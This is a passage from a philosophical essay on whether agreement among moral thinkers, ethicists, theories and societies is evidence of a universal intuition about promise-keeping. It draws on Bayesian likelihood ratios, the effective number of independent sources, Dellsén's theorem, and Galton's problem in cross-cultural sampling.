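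Goldman mentions a related worry, raised by feminist philosophers, that a community of experts can overlook evidence because it excludes or underrepresents some points of view. Wright compares ten identical experts, each deciding alone, to someone checking the same evidence ten times. Even if the thinkers did not copy one another, they may still be atypical.

### Counting voices

If three of the five thinkers took their view of promises from one source, there are only three independent opinions, those of the source and the two other thinkers. The probability that all three agree is $0.95^3$, or 0.857, if there is an intuition, and 0.25 if there is not. The likelihood ratio falls from about 12 to 3.4.

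| Independent voices among the five | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the intuition, starting from 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 76% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

Sharing a source makes thinkers more likely to be unanimous whether the claim is true or false, but it quadruples the probability of unanimity if the claim is false and adds only a tenth to the probability if it is true. Wright shows that dependence alone does not produce this pattern. Dependent experts agree more often in general, but their agreement is weaker evidence only if the extra agreement occurs disproportionately when the claim is false. This is usually the case for thinkers who share a source, because they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true.

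We can decide which thinkers to count as one by asking whether we should have expected their agreement in advance, a test from *Belief dependence* (Barnett, 2019). If we could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one of them holding it. When we make the prediction here, we have to assume that there is no universal intuition, because anyone who already believed in one would expect even complete strangers to agree.

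Most influence is only partial, so merging thinkers completely is too severe. The usual approach is to estimate the correlation $r$ between each pair, which is 0 for independent thinkers and 1 for thinkers who always match. If $m$ people answer a question and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average answer is $(1+(m-1)r)/m$ times the variance of a single answer. With $n$ independent people it would be $1/n$ times as large. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of thinkers:

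$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Ten thinkers with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent thinkers. A hundred count as only 3.3, and no number of them can count as more than $1/r$. This is a large reduction for a correlation that sounds mild, since on an evenly divided question it means that two thinkers match 65 per cent of the time instead of 50. The $r$ in the formula has to be the correlation that remains once the hypothesis is fixed, or the formula would discount agreement that comes from the intuition being tested.

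The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to unanimity, which also depends on how the influence works. If ten thinkers all copy one source on the same 30 per cent of evenly divided issues and otherwise decide alone, the correlation between any two of them is 0.3, and they will be unanimous about 30 per cent of the time. If each instead copies the source on a separately chosen 55 per cent of issues, the correlation is still about 0.3, but they will be unanimous only about 8 per cent of the time. Ten independent thinkers would be unanimous about 0.2 per cent of the time.

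### Whether conditional independence comes too cheaply

Hudson thinks the standard definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experiment detects some fact slightly better than chance, and someone runs it again an hour later. He argues that once we assume the fact, the first result has no bearing on the second, so the two runs are conditionally independent. The same is true of any further runs, so repeating the experiment enough times would raise support for the claim to its maximum, even though agreement was supposed to be persuasive because its sources vary. Similarly, someone could ask one Stoic the same question about promises on five successive days and count his answers as five independent agreements.

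But those five answers are not conditionally independent. Even if there is no universal intuition, Monday's yes makes Tuesday's almost certain because the same man with the same opinions is answering, so the equation for not-$H$ fails. Conditional independence is a further claim about how the answers came about, and assuming a hypothesis does not establish it. Hudson's objection works better against people who make that claim without checking it. He is right that they miss how sources can share causes that have nothing to do with whether what they report is true. In one of his examples, ten witnesses report the same licence plate on a cab, but the driver has a device that changes the characters on display. The witnesses agree because they have similar eyesight and share an alphabet, but the number is wrong.

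Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proposed a remedy in 2013, which Hudson discusses. They require the thinkers' judgments to be independent given their common causes and the truth of the matter. Suppose there is no intuition, and that half of all schools teach children to keep promises while the other half teach them to admire cunning. Nine in ten pupils from the first kind of school endorse keeping promises, as do one in ten from the second. A survey of everybody would find opinion evenly divided, which suggests a 0.0625 chance that five thinkers agree. If all five went to the same kind of school, the chance is $0.9^5 + 0.1^5$, or 0.59. Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because the thinkers are independent once the school is fixed. But if the probability of unanimity given an intuition is still 0.774, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3. In practice, meeting the condition means taking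 the base rate from people with the same formative influences as the thinkers.

Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that large groups are sometimes less reliable than single individuals. When a common cause misleads the members of a group, each new member makes a wrong majority more likely. Similarly, a hundred more graduates of the first kind of school would tell us a lot about what the school taught.

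Hudson adds that a critic has to show that a common cause exists, since anyone can allege one. The Church influenced sixteenth-century believers in an earth-centred universe, but modern science likewise influences people who now put the sun at the centre, and nobody discounts their belief for that reason.

### How people judge agreement, and when it should worry them

Ordinary readers allow for a shared bias, though probably not enough. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, first used simulations of independent, unbiased agents to test what agreement indicates when nobody knows how competent the informants are. They generated large populations of agents whose numerical estimates scattered around the truth, some narrowly and some widely, and sorted the agents into groups. Groups whose estimates were closer together were more accurate, whatever the group's size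 or mix of competence. The same held when agents chose among a few options. Closer agreement also indicated more competent agents, but this relation was weaker and sometimes very weak.

The six experiments, with 1,197 participants in Britain, tested whether people draw these inferences. In the first, participants saw several players' estimates in an unknown game and guessed what the right answer was. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence was 4.56 when the estimates were close together and 3.19 when they were scattered.

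In the third experiment, the informants were experts predicting the price of a stock. When the experts had no stake in the price, closer agreement raised their perceived accuracy by 1.88 points. Other participants learned that all the experts had bought the stock and would profit if people believed in a particular price. Agreement on that price is then weak evidence of accuracy, but it still raised the rating by 0.89 points. In the fifth experiment, financial advisers recommended one of three investments. Each step towards unanimity added 12.3 percentage points to an adviser's perceived chance of being right if the advisers had no stake in the options, and 9.3 if they had all put money into the same one.

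Two results were less expected. Participants were slightly more confident in estimates that informants had made after a long discussion than in independent ones. Pfänder and colleagues note that this may be reasonable, because discussion improves accuracy in many tasks. Participants also gave agreement no more weight when informants had ten options than when they had three, although coincidence is much less likely with ten. If readers of moral philosophy behave similarly, they will overrate agreement among five thinkers from one church and underrate agreement on an issue with many plausible positions.

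Perfect agreement in a large group can be a reason for suspicion. In *Religious Belief and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Warman and De Brasi describe this paradox of unanimity with the example of an authoritarian leader who wins 100 per cent of the vote. Even if every citizen supported the leader, a few would spoil their ballots or mark the wrong name by accident, so it is more likely that somebody rigged the election.

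The same reasoning applies to a universal intuition that each thinker follows with probability 0.95. Suppose we are sure that the intuition exists, but allow a 1 per cent chance that some common fault, such as censorship, has made every surviving text say yes, whatever the thinkers believed. Five unanimous thinkers hardly change that figure, because five would agree 77 per cent of the time without a fault. A hundred would be unanimous only 0.6 per cent of the time without one, so their unanimity raises the probability of a fault from 1 to 63 per cent. Ninety-five yeses and five noes would be more reassuring, because they rule out a fault that makes every text say yes. Defenders of a moral universal should therefore welcome a few dissenters in a large sample, though they often treat them as an embarrassment.

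### Philosophers as witnesses

In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (2024), Julia Smith argues that agreement among philosophers gives us not even a provisional reason to believe what they agree on. She bases this on doubts about their competence, not their independence. She argues that people do not weigh evidence impartially on questions where they already have convictions, and that philosophy does less than other disciplines to correct for this. On independence, she says that philosophers read and influence one another but seldom adopt a view merely because a leading figure holds it, and that journals reward originality. She also cites Estlund's result that when some people partly follow opinion leaders, the effect is the same as having a smaller group.

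Smith's doubt threatens the argument that agreement shows a moral view is true, but thinkers don't have to be good judges of morality for their agreement to be evidence of a universal intuition. If a philosopher always reasons his way back to what he first believed, his work can still be good evidence of what that was. But those beliefs might come from human nature or from his upbringing, and we can't tell which from his treatise. Smith's case for independence also fits living professionals better than medieval commentators, whose job was largely to pass on what earlier authors had written.

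The Uppsala proposal, *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, takes a different approach, suggesting that people's beliefs are independent to the extent that they are not open to the same doubts about reliability. A guru's disciples add no further evidence because any doubt about the guru applies equally to them. People who used different data, methods or background assumptions are open to different doubts, so their shared conclusion does not depend on any single data set, method or assumption being sound. The proposal presents this as an idea to investigate and admits that it is difficult to decide when two people have used "the same" method.

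When thinkers' agreement is offered as evidence of a universal intuition, the worry is that something else produced their verdict. Perhaps the theologian was bound by a creed, the jurist earned his living from contracts, and the novelist had been jilted. If each explanation has a 30 per cent chance of being correct, and the three are unrelated, the chance that all three are correct is less than 3 per cent. But if all three thinkers were bound by the same creed, a single explanation with a 30 per cent chance of being correct could account for all their verdicts. Whether very different worldviews are enough to establish independence is a separate question.

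### A checklist for tracing influence

1. **Work out who could have read whom.** List each thinker's dates, languages and teachers, and find out which books were available where they lived. A thinker who could not have met an idea through any known route is worth more than several who might have.
2. **Look for acknowledged debts.** Citations, letters, lecture notes and library catalogues are the obvious places. Silence proves little, because many authors borrowed without saying so.
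3. **Compare the details.** Two authors who both say that promises bind may have thought of it separately. Cicero also says that Agamemnon should have broken his vow rather than sacrifice his daughter, and Ambrose says much the same of Jephthah in the Book of Judges. A shared exception with a matching example points to borrowing.
4. **Find the earliest statement of the view.** A letter that a thinker wrote before meeting the supposed source is better evidence than the mature treatise.
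5. **List what the thinkers had in common besides books.** This includes religion, profession, rank, sex, patrons and the penalties for dissent. Where possible, take the base rate from people who shared these things.
6. **Ask how the texts survived.** Find out who copied them and what the copyists let go, and search for dissenters in fragments, court records and hostile quotations.
7. **Merge the thinkers who share a source, and calculate again.** Do this once with only the proven links and once with every plausible one. If the first count leaves four voices and the second leaves two, the likelihood ratio lies somewhere between 6.5 and 1.8, and both figures belong in the published result.

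## Whether disagreement on other issues makes the agreement stronger evidence

The table shows that the five thinkers disagree about usury, suicide, duelling and nearly everything else. This is evidence that they did not copy their view of promises from one another, because people who copied one another would probably have copied more than one opinion. Philosophers of science have given this argument a precise form. It is a good argument, but it rules out less than it seems to, so the table does not replace the slow work of tracing who read whom.

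### Dellsén's theorem

Disagreement among experts often makes outsiders trust them less. Climate scientists have argued over whether global warming paused for a time, and sceptics cite the dispute as a reason to doubt that human activity contributes to warming, even though nearly all of those scientists agree that it does. Experts sometimes expect this reaction. In the 1950s the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists to report on safe exposure to atomic radiation. The panel published what it agreed on and apparently hid many of its disagreements for fear of losing its authority.

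Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018), argues for the opposite reaction. Let $C$ be the fact that the experts agree on one theory, $D$ the fact that they disagree about other theories in the same field, and $J$ the claim that their evidence really justifies the theory they agree on. A layperson who already knows $C$ then learns $D$. The theorem is that this makes $J$ more probable,

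$$P(J \mid C, D) > P(J \mid C)$$

exactly when

$$P(D \mid C, J) > P(D \mid C, \text{not-}J)$$

Disagreement on other issues makes the agreement stronger evidence if experts who agree on a justified theory are more likely to disagree about other things than experts who agree on an unjustified one.

The proof is short. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(J \mid C, D) = P(J \mid C) \times \frac{P(D \mid C, J)}{P(D \mid C)}$$

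so learning $D$ raises the probability of $J$ exactly when $P(D \mid C, J)$ is greater than $P(D \mid C)$. But $J$ is either true or false, so $P(D \mid C)$ is a weighted average of $P(D \mid C, J)$ and $P(D \mid C, \text{not-}J)$. A number is greater than a weighted average of itself and a second number exactly when it is greater than the second number, and that is the condition. (This assumes that $C$ alone does not settle whether $J$ is true.)

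The condition doesn't follow from the algebra, and anyone can coherently deny it. Dellsén thinks it usually holds, because experts who agree on an unjustified theory presumably agree easily, and so would have agreed on other theories in their field too. He also mentions Mill's idea that disagreement keeps a group critical, which makes it less likely to settle on something unjustified.

He restates the argument as a choice between two explanations. The experts either examined the evidence critically or followed their peers or some authority. Agreement on a single theory fits both equally well. If the experts also disagree about neighbouring theories, critical examination can explain that, since the evidence on those theories may be less clear. The second explanation becomes more complicated, because it has to include a special reason why the experts didn't follow their peers or an authority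 on those theories too.

One could object that disagreement is a sign of irrationality, and that irrational people are unreliable even where they agree. Dellsén replies that wide disagreement suggests at most that *some* of the experts are irrational, and that the rational ones accept the consensus theory too.

His argument requires the agreement and the disagreements to belong to the same field, so physicists' disagreement about the existence of God is no reason to trust their physics. It also requires that there be facts for the experts to be right about. If no moral claim is true or justified, he says, the argument does not apply to agreement about morality.

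### Putting a shared intuition in place of justification

The proof holds for any claim $J$, so $J$ can now be the claim that a shared intuition produced the agreement about promises. Wide disagreement on other issues then supports $J$ exactly when that disagreement is more probable if a shared intuition produced the agreement than if something else did.

With this change the argument no longer needs moral facts, since there is a fact about why five people said yes even if there are no moral facts. The disagreements no longer have to be in a single field, but they do have to be on issues where copying would have led to agreement. Suppose the worry is that all five took their morals from the same church. Disagreement about divorce, on which the church had firm views, would be evidence against this, but disagreement about the best metre for an epic would not.

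Dellsén gives a reason to believe the condition, but it doesn't apply to five authors scattered over several centuries, who never set a threshold for reaching a consensus. The natural replacement is the enthusiast's idea that traditions pass on opinions together. But "something else" covers several rival explanations, and only some of them predict agreement on other issues.

Suppose a reader who has learned of the agreement assigns a probability of 0.3 to a shared intuition, 0.5 to a common tradition and 0.2 to luck. The reader then learns that the five agree on other issues no more than strangers would. This has a probability of 0.8 if the agreement about promises came from an intuition or from luck, but only 0.1 if it came from a common tradition. The third column below is the product of the first two, rescaled to add up to 1.

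| Source of the agreement | Before learning of the disagreement | Chance of wide disagreement elsewhere | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared intuition | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Common tradition | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Luck | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The condition holds, since 0.8 is well above 0.3, the weighted average for the two rivals. The probability of a shared intuition rises from 0.3 to 0.53. But the probability of luck rises by the same factor, so the odds between intuition and luck are still 3 to 2. Disagreement on other issues is evidence against copying but not against chance, because people who agreed on one issue by accident would probably disagree on many others. Even if the disagreement had ruled out a common tradition, the probability of a shared intuition would have risen only to 0.6.

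A reader who found the agreement about promises by searching fifty issues should also have started with a much higher probability that it was luck. If the starting probabilities are 0.1 for intuition, 0.3 for tradition and 0.6 for luck, the same disagreement raises intuition to 0.14 and luck to 0.81. The reader mainly learns that the agreement was probably an accident.

There is some reason to doubt the other numbers too. If human nature gives people an intuition about promises, it probably gives them intuitions about other things, and these should produce some further agreement. Suppose this lowers the chance of wide disagreement under a shared intuition from 0.8 to 0.4. In the original example, the probability of the intuition then rises only to 0.36, and luck becomes more probable than the intuition, at 0.48. So stressing that the thinkers agree on nothing else may weaken the case for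 a shared intuition.

People often accept only part of a tradition, whereas the figure of 0.1 for a common tradition assumes that they accept all of it. Ambrose modelled his book on Cicero's while rejecting Cicero's religion, so wide disagreement between them isn't evidence that he reached his view of promises independently. If wide disagreement has a probability of 0.5 under a common tradition, the probability of a universal intuition rises only from 0.3 to 0.37, and a common tradition is still slightly more probable, at 0.38.

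Shared circumstances, which the table leaves out, can produce agreement on one issue without producing it on others, as luck can. People who lend money want promises kept, but lending gives them no particular view on suicide. If they share only this interest, we should expect them to agree about promises and disagree elsewhere, just as we would if they shared only an intuition about promises. Dellsén could answer that an explanation is more complicated when it relies on a cause confined to one issue. This may be fair for scientists judging neighbouring theories, but in morality motives that bear on only one issue are common, and the intuition the enthusiast proposes is also a cause confined to one issue.

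A few dissenters on the agreed issue itself can also be evidence that the thinkers didn't copy each other. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a group whose members adopt the majority view should have no dissenters. This is of little use with only five thinkers, where a single dissenter already counts slightly against a strong intuition.

### Backgrounds that pull in opposite directions

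The enthusiast's argument is more promising when it is based on why the thinkers disagree, rather than how often. *The Significance of Agreement Despite Irrelevant Factors*, an abstract for a talk by the philosopher Tammo Lossau, concerns influences on belief that have nothing to do with whether the belief is true, such as wealth, upbringing or the kind of philosophy someone studied first. Agreement between conservatives and liberals about free speech can make headlines because people expect their different backgrounds to lead them to different views. If they agree anyway, their backgrounds cannot fully explain what both sides believe, and something else must have outweighed the influence of background on at least one side.

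Lossau attributes the agreement to evidence, but in the search for a universal intuition, it could equally be due to an intuition. Either way, the strength of the agreement as evidence depends on which way each thinker's background inclines them on the issue in question. In the earlier example, a thinker with no particular leaning said yes with probability 0.95 if there was an intuition and 0.5 if there was not, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these probabilities are 0.97 and 0.9 for a thinker whose worldview favours promises, and 0.7 and 0.2 for one whose worldview opposes them. The ratios are then about 1.1 and 3.5, so a yes from the second thinker is stronger evidence of an intuition.

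| Two thinkers who both say yes | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Both worldviews favour promises | 1.2 |
| Neither worldview leans either way | 3.6 |
| One favours promises, one opposes them | 3.8 |
| Both oppose them | 12 |

When two thinkers make the same moral judgment, their agreement is much better evidence of a universal intuition if their other beliefs pull them in opposite directions on it than if those beliefs lead both of them towards it. But it is hardly better evidence than agreement between two people with no leaning either way. The valuable evidence comes from thinkers whose other beliefs give them reason to reject the judgment. An egoist who thinks that everyone should pursue their own advantage, but still condemns breaking a promise for gain, provides as much evidence as several theologians who believe that God enforces contracts. It makes no difference whether the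 egoist and the theologians also disagree about usury.

Lossau adds that people with opposed backgrounds may still have something else in common. If the conservative and the liberal are both very rich, this may be why they agree about tax. He also sees a difficulty for permissivists, who hold that the same evidence can allow more than one rational response. If they are right, it is unclear why agreement on one response should be evidence of anything. This is not a problem when looking for a shared intuition, and may even help. If several answers are rational and people still choose the same one, something besides reason must have led them to it.

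Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* sets out an influential 2003 proposal by Aviezer Tucker about how varied a group must be before its agreement counts as evidence. On Tucker's view, shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus if the group is uncoerced, large and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that its members do not all share some other property that could explain the agreement, such as an ideology or an interest. He compares such a group to a controlled experiment, in which the test group has nothing in common except the thing under test. The group must be large because a small varied group, such as one of five people, could easily agree by accident.

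Miriam Solomon had already argued that even large, varied groups can agree by accident, when different biases happen to favour the same answer. Miller illustrates this with stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors blamed excess acid and dismissed the theory that bacteria were responsible. Three largely unrelated pressures supported this mistake. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies held patents on antacids, which patients had to keep taking, whereas a single course of antibiotics would cure them.

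Tucker replies that such coincidences are improbable, since the probability of many separate biases all favouring one view is the product of their individual probabilities, which is almost zero. Miller objects that this describes unanimous agreement. If each of 100 people accepts a view with probability 0.95, they will hardly ever all accept it, but at least 90 of them will about 99 per cent of the time. He adds that people with many interests and views "are almost bound to agree on occasion on some things". This is the look-elsewhere problem again. If the separate motives of a few thinkers have a 3 per cent chance of leading them to the same view on any one issue, they will agree in this way on an average of 1.5 issues out of fifty.

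Miller's own account keeps social diversity as one of three conditions for inferring shared knowledge, along with common standards and varied, apparently consistent evidence. He imagines a consensus, based on several kinds of study, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. A reader then discovers that tobacco companies helped to fund every study. The variety of methods is no longer reassuring, because all the studies share a possible source of bias. A diverse group guards against known influences like this and also, he suggests, against unknown ones, much as randomisation does in a clinical trial. This comparison gives the five thinkers' agreement too much credit, because randomisation relies on chance to assign people to groups, whereas somebody chose these five, probably for differences that are interesting to read about.

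### The intersection of independent lies

Biologists face a related problem because their mathematical models all simplify nature in ways that are strictly false. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommends studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models give similar results, those results probably do not depend on the simplifications.

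His example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, so that they can cope with a range of conditions. One of his models has two distinct environments, another has a continuous range of them, and a third adds simple genetics. All three support the claim. The enthusiast can argue similarly that Stoic physics and utilitarian arithmetic may both be wrong, but that both lead to the conclusion that we should keep promises, so this conclusion does not depend on either being right.

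Levins also describes a result that looks robust but isn't. Two quite different models imply that a population with a high natural growth rate will be smaller on average. But in both models, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. This unintended effect of how the growth rate was defined explains both results. Adding predators from outside to the simpler model can reverse the conclusion. Levins could find the shared effect because the models were written as equations. A reader who suspects that Stoicism and utilitarianism share some unnoticed feature has no equations to inspect, and can't test whether a dead philosopher would have reached the same verdict without one of his assumptions.

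Defenders of this method have tried to justify it with probabilities. *The epistemic value of independent lies* disputes one such attempt, by Kuorikoski and colleagues (2010), arguing that it requires a kind of probabilistic independence that the results of different models cannot have. The paper revises this requirement to repair the argument, but finds that the repaired argument still fails in most cases, if not all.

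Hudson rejects the method with a counterexample. Three people in the sixteenth century believe that the sun goes round the earth. One trusts the Church, another has no interest in the Church but finds Copernicus unconvincing, and the third has read Ptolemy but not Copernicus. Their differences cancel out, leaving the belief they share, which is false. He makes the same point with an invented kind of animal that includes all horses and all dogs. Genetic tests, casual observers and expert advisers could all pick out the same animals as members, although no such natural kind exists.

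This is a serious objection to inferring that a shared belief is true, but a much weaker one to inferring that it reflects a human universal. The astronomical case may even support the second inference. Hudson explains the three believers' agreement by their common awareness of a universe that looks a certain way to human beings. To someone standing on the earth, the sun does seem to move. If that is the explanation, the agreement correctly indicates something widespread in human perception, even though the belief is false. The same could be true of agreement on a moral intuition.

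The case of the horses and dogs is more troubling, because the agreement comes from a category that somebody devised beforehand. Someone who groups a Stoic's remarks on good faith, a theologian's on vows and a jurist's on contracts under "promises" may be applying a category that none of the three used.

### What ethicists agree about

Respondents to two recent surveys disagreed about moral theory but agreed about many moral issues. For the first, the organiser recruited people mainly through two popular philosophy blogs and analysed the answers of 364 who had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, about nine in ten of whom worked on ethics. Volunteers from blogs may be unusual, so the second survey used a random sample of American philosophy departments. Of the 136 ethicists invited, 48 took part.

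The respondents divided fairly evenly over which normative theory is correct, and they also divided over what justifies punishment. On most of the roughly 100 issues in the surveys, however, one side had a clear majority. Leaving out people with no opinion, 91 per cent in the first survey thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester, though only 51 per cent thought so for the third. Among those who worked on punishment, 85 per cent thought capital punishment should be illegal. In the second survey, 98 per cent thought governments are justified in allowing same-sex marriage.

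Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one, so a shared political outlook may have produced the majorities. The organiser replies that if ethicists were prone to groupthink, they should also agree on normative theory, and they plainly don't. People who reach the same verdict from rival theories do so at least partly independently.

This reply fails Dellsén's condition. Disagreement about theory counts against a common political outlook as the explanation of the agreement only if that outlook would have made such disagreement less likely. But being a liberal does not commit anyone to Kantianism or consequentialism. A department of like-minded liberals would probably divide over normative theory about as much as a department of independent reasoners, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

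The reply also assumes that ethicists get their verdicts from their theories. DeGrazia (2023) observes in *Leveraging a Sturdy Norm* that even ethicists appeal to ethical theories less often than one might expect, and that in his experience the most powerful ethical arguments rarely appeal to them. If ethicists mostly argue from more specific norms that their readers already accept, their theoretical differences may have little effect on their verdicts. The respondents' division over cutting police budgets and over giving preference by race or gender in hiring is better evidence against a party line, because a common political outlook should have produced agreement on those issues.

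The organiser's other main argument, that being conservative did not reliably predict a respondent's answers, is right on some issues but not others. In the first survey, 80 per cent of conservatives favoured background checks for all gun sales, and 55 per cent thought that governments are justified in allowing same-sex marriage. But only 11 per cent thought that abortion should be legal in the first trimester, compared with 91 per cent of all respondents. Similarly, 21 per cent of conservatives thought that assisted dying is permissible, compared with 78 per cent of specialists in the subject and a slightly higher share of respondents overall.

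The second survey cannot settle the matter because it appears to have included only four conservatives. Nearly all its percentages for conservatives are multiples of 25, and the few exceptions are about two-thirds, which fits if one of the four sometimes had no opinion. The 75 per cent of conservatives who supported legal abortion in the first trimester were presumably three people.

A large majority can conceal a disagreement of this kind. If there were ten liberals to every conservative, leaving out people in the political middle, the overall figure would be 91 per cent if 99 per cent of liberals and 11 per cent of conservatives agreed. If the two groups were equal in size and those percentages stayed the same, the overall figure would be 55 per cent.

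Slavery is the most instructive of the few issues on which nobody in the second survey dissented. All the respondents thought chattel slavery immoral, though they belonged to rival schools of moral theory and the survey asked them separately. Many societies have practised slavery and defended it, so this judgement has not historically been a human universal, although the enthusiast's reasoning implies that it should be. These ethicists share a modern moral culture that condemns slavery firmly and leaves people free to disagree about normative theory. A common tradition can therefore produce complete agreement on one issue among people who differ widely on others, and nobody could tell this from the table without the historical record.

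### When ethical theories converge

Someone who gives up on agreement between thinkers might appeal instead to agreement between their theories. In *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory*, Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026) observe that consequentialism, Kantianism, contractualism, virtue ethics and common-sense morality appear to have the same practical implications in many situations. This is naturally reassuring, and they ask what could justify the reassurance. They distinguish several kinds of convergence and propose a way to think about its significance. Their conclusion is largely negative. They argue that even on non-sceptical assumptions common in moral epistemology, it is harder to explain why convergence should matter than most people would probably think.

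There is a simple justification for relying on what the five theories agree on, but it supports less than people want. Suppose a reader gives each theory a probability of 0.18 of being correct and leaves 0.1 for the possibility that none of them is. If keeping a certain promise is right according to all five, then it is right with a probability of at least 0.9, and the reader doesn't have to choose between the theories. But the 0.9 is just the reader's original confidence that one of the five is correct. The agreement hasn't raised it, so it gives no reassurance to anyone who suspects that all five share a mistake.

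Convergence can be evidence in its own right only if the theories are independent in some sense. Kappel and colleagues seem right to doubt that they are, because moral philosophers build and repair their theories by testing them against much the same judgements about cases. If a version of consequentialism implies that people may break promises whenever it suits them, its defenders usually revise it or explain the implication away. Uppsala University's research project *Hidden Convergence in Ethics* is investigating whether the most advanced versions of the rival traditions are also growing more alike, partly in response to the same problems about future generations and coordination.

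If philosophers of every school adjust their theories until promises come out binding, the theories don't agree independently, but the philosophers probably find the judgement compelling before they have a theory to support it. The adjustments are therefore better evidence of an intuition than the agreement alone. But they are evidence only about these philosophers, most of whom trained in the same few traditions. On whether the intuition is universal, the philosophers should count as only a few independent sources, however many theories they have produced.

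## Testing the claim across societies

Even if a thousand philosophers had separately reached the same verdict on promises, we would learn only what people who write philosophy think. A claim about humanity also covers the many populations that have left no writing. The direct way to test it is to find out what people in many different societies judge, including the great majority who never write down their reasons.

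Societies then take the place of thinkers in the rows of the enthusiast's table, and the earlier worries about wording, searching and copying all come back. A careful researcher works through five steps:

1. Choose the societies by a rule, before finding out what their members think about the issue.
2. Define the judgement, including its scope, its exceptions and what would count as dissent.
3. Collect evidence by questioning people, or code it from ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living among a people. Coders should not know which answer the researcher hopes for.
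4. Record a missing answer as missing, and never as a yes.
5. Look for counterexamples in the societies most likely to supply them.

When applied to a population, the definition also needs a threshold. In the Pew survey, 53 per cent of French adults condemned affairs, and a researcher has to decide whether that is enough to count France as condemning them. According to a short essay on the website Prosocial World, people in every society disagree, often violently, about which acts are immoral. If so, a single answer for a whole society always leaves out some dissenters.

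### Two societies, three, or many

Norenzayan and Heine, who drew up the scale of universals, also describe three research strategies, which suit different questions.

The simplest test is to compare two populations that differ in as many ways as possible, such as Canadian students and foragers in Tanzania. If both condemn breaking a promise, the reason is unlikely to be schooling, wealth or religion, because the two populations differ so much in all three. The judgement is then a serious candidate for a universal. If one population clearly lacks the judgement, that refutes the claim that all populations share it. But the difference is hard to explain, because almost anything in their lives might have caused it.

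Triangulation adds a third population to separate the possible causes of a difference. Suppose the students excuse people who break a promise by accident and the foragers do not. The researcher might then study villagers who went to school but live among relatives and rarely deal with strangers, as the foragers do. If the villagers answer as the students do, schooling is the more likely cause. Triangulation is the right choice for explaining a difference, but it doesn't estimate how common the difference is.

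Only a survey of many societies can support the claim that nearly every population shares a judgement. A researcher covering sixty societies can't spend years studying each one in depth, so most large surveys rely on ethnographies that other people wrote for other purposes.

### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor told a meeting in London which customs of marriage and descent tended to occur together in some 350 peoples. Francis Galton, the statistician who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the 350 were independent, since several might have taken a custom from one source. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem. Societies that share ancestors or neighbours are not independent cases, and one may have borrowed from another, as Ambrose did from Cicero.

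In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues asked people at eight field sites what makes someone good. Speaking politely ranked high among Indo-Mauritians and fairly high among Indo-Fijians, but low everywhere else. Although these two groups live on islands in different oceans, both descend from Indian migrants, who may have brought the value with them. Religion also links distant sites. Three of the other six, in Vanuatu, Brazil and Fiji, are Christian, so a rule that all three shared might come from the same scripture.

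The loss of information can be large even if most pairs of societies are unrelated. Suppose sixty societies fall into twenty groups of three, and the members of each group always agree because they inherited their rules from one parent society. Each society then matches only two of the other 59 for this reason, so the average correlation between pairs is 2/59, or about 0.034. That sounds negligible, but the formula for the effective number gives

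$$\frac{60}{1+59\times\frac{2}{59}} = 20$$

One remedy is to choose societies that are distantly related. The Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies with every paragraph labelled by subject, includes a sample of sixty societies built for this purpose. Its designers divided the world into sixty regions and drew one well-documented society at random from each. This mostly keeps close neighbours out of the sample, but it can't remove the influence of old migrations, empires and missions.

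The other remedy is statistical. A researcher can use a family tree of languages as a rough record of which societies share ancestors, and a map to measure the distances between them. A statistical model then estimates from the data how much more alike two societies tend to be if they separated recently or live close together. Similarities that ancestry or proximity would predict count for less as evidence.

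Such models help less with universals than with customs that vary. If all sixty societies condemn breaking promises, the researcher has no variation from which to estimate how closely the judgement follows ancestry, and must use an estimate from another trait. The strength of the evidence also depends on how easily societies lose a rule. Suppose that without a shared intuition, half of the societies with a rule about promises would drop it every thousand years. If three societies separated from one parent 3,000 years ago and had no contact afterwards, each would still have the parent's rule with probability 1/8, and all three with probability 1/512. Their agreement would then be strong evidence that something sustains the rule, and counting them as one case would discard that evidence. If societies hardly ever drop rules, the agreement is evidence of little except that the parent had the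 rule.

### What a record without exceptions rules out

Suppose a share $p$ of societies are exceptions to a supposed universal, and a researcher studies $n$ independent societies. The chance of missing every exception is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest share of exceptions that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If sixty independent societies all share an intuition, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of societies that lack it is 4.9 per cent. If the true share were any higher, a sample of sixty would contain an exception more than 95 per cent of the time. The limit is 14 per cent for a sample equivalent to twenty independent societies and 78 per cent for two, which is why a comparison of two depends so heavily on picking populations that are likely to differ. Getting the limit down to 1 per cent takes 299 independent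 societies, and only a study of every society could establish that there are no exceptions.

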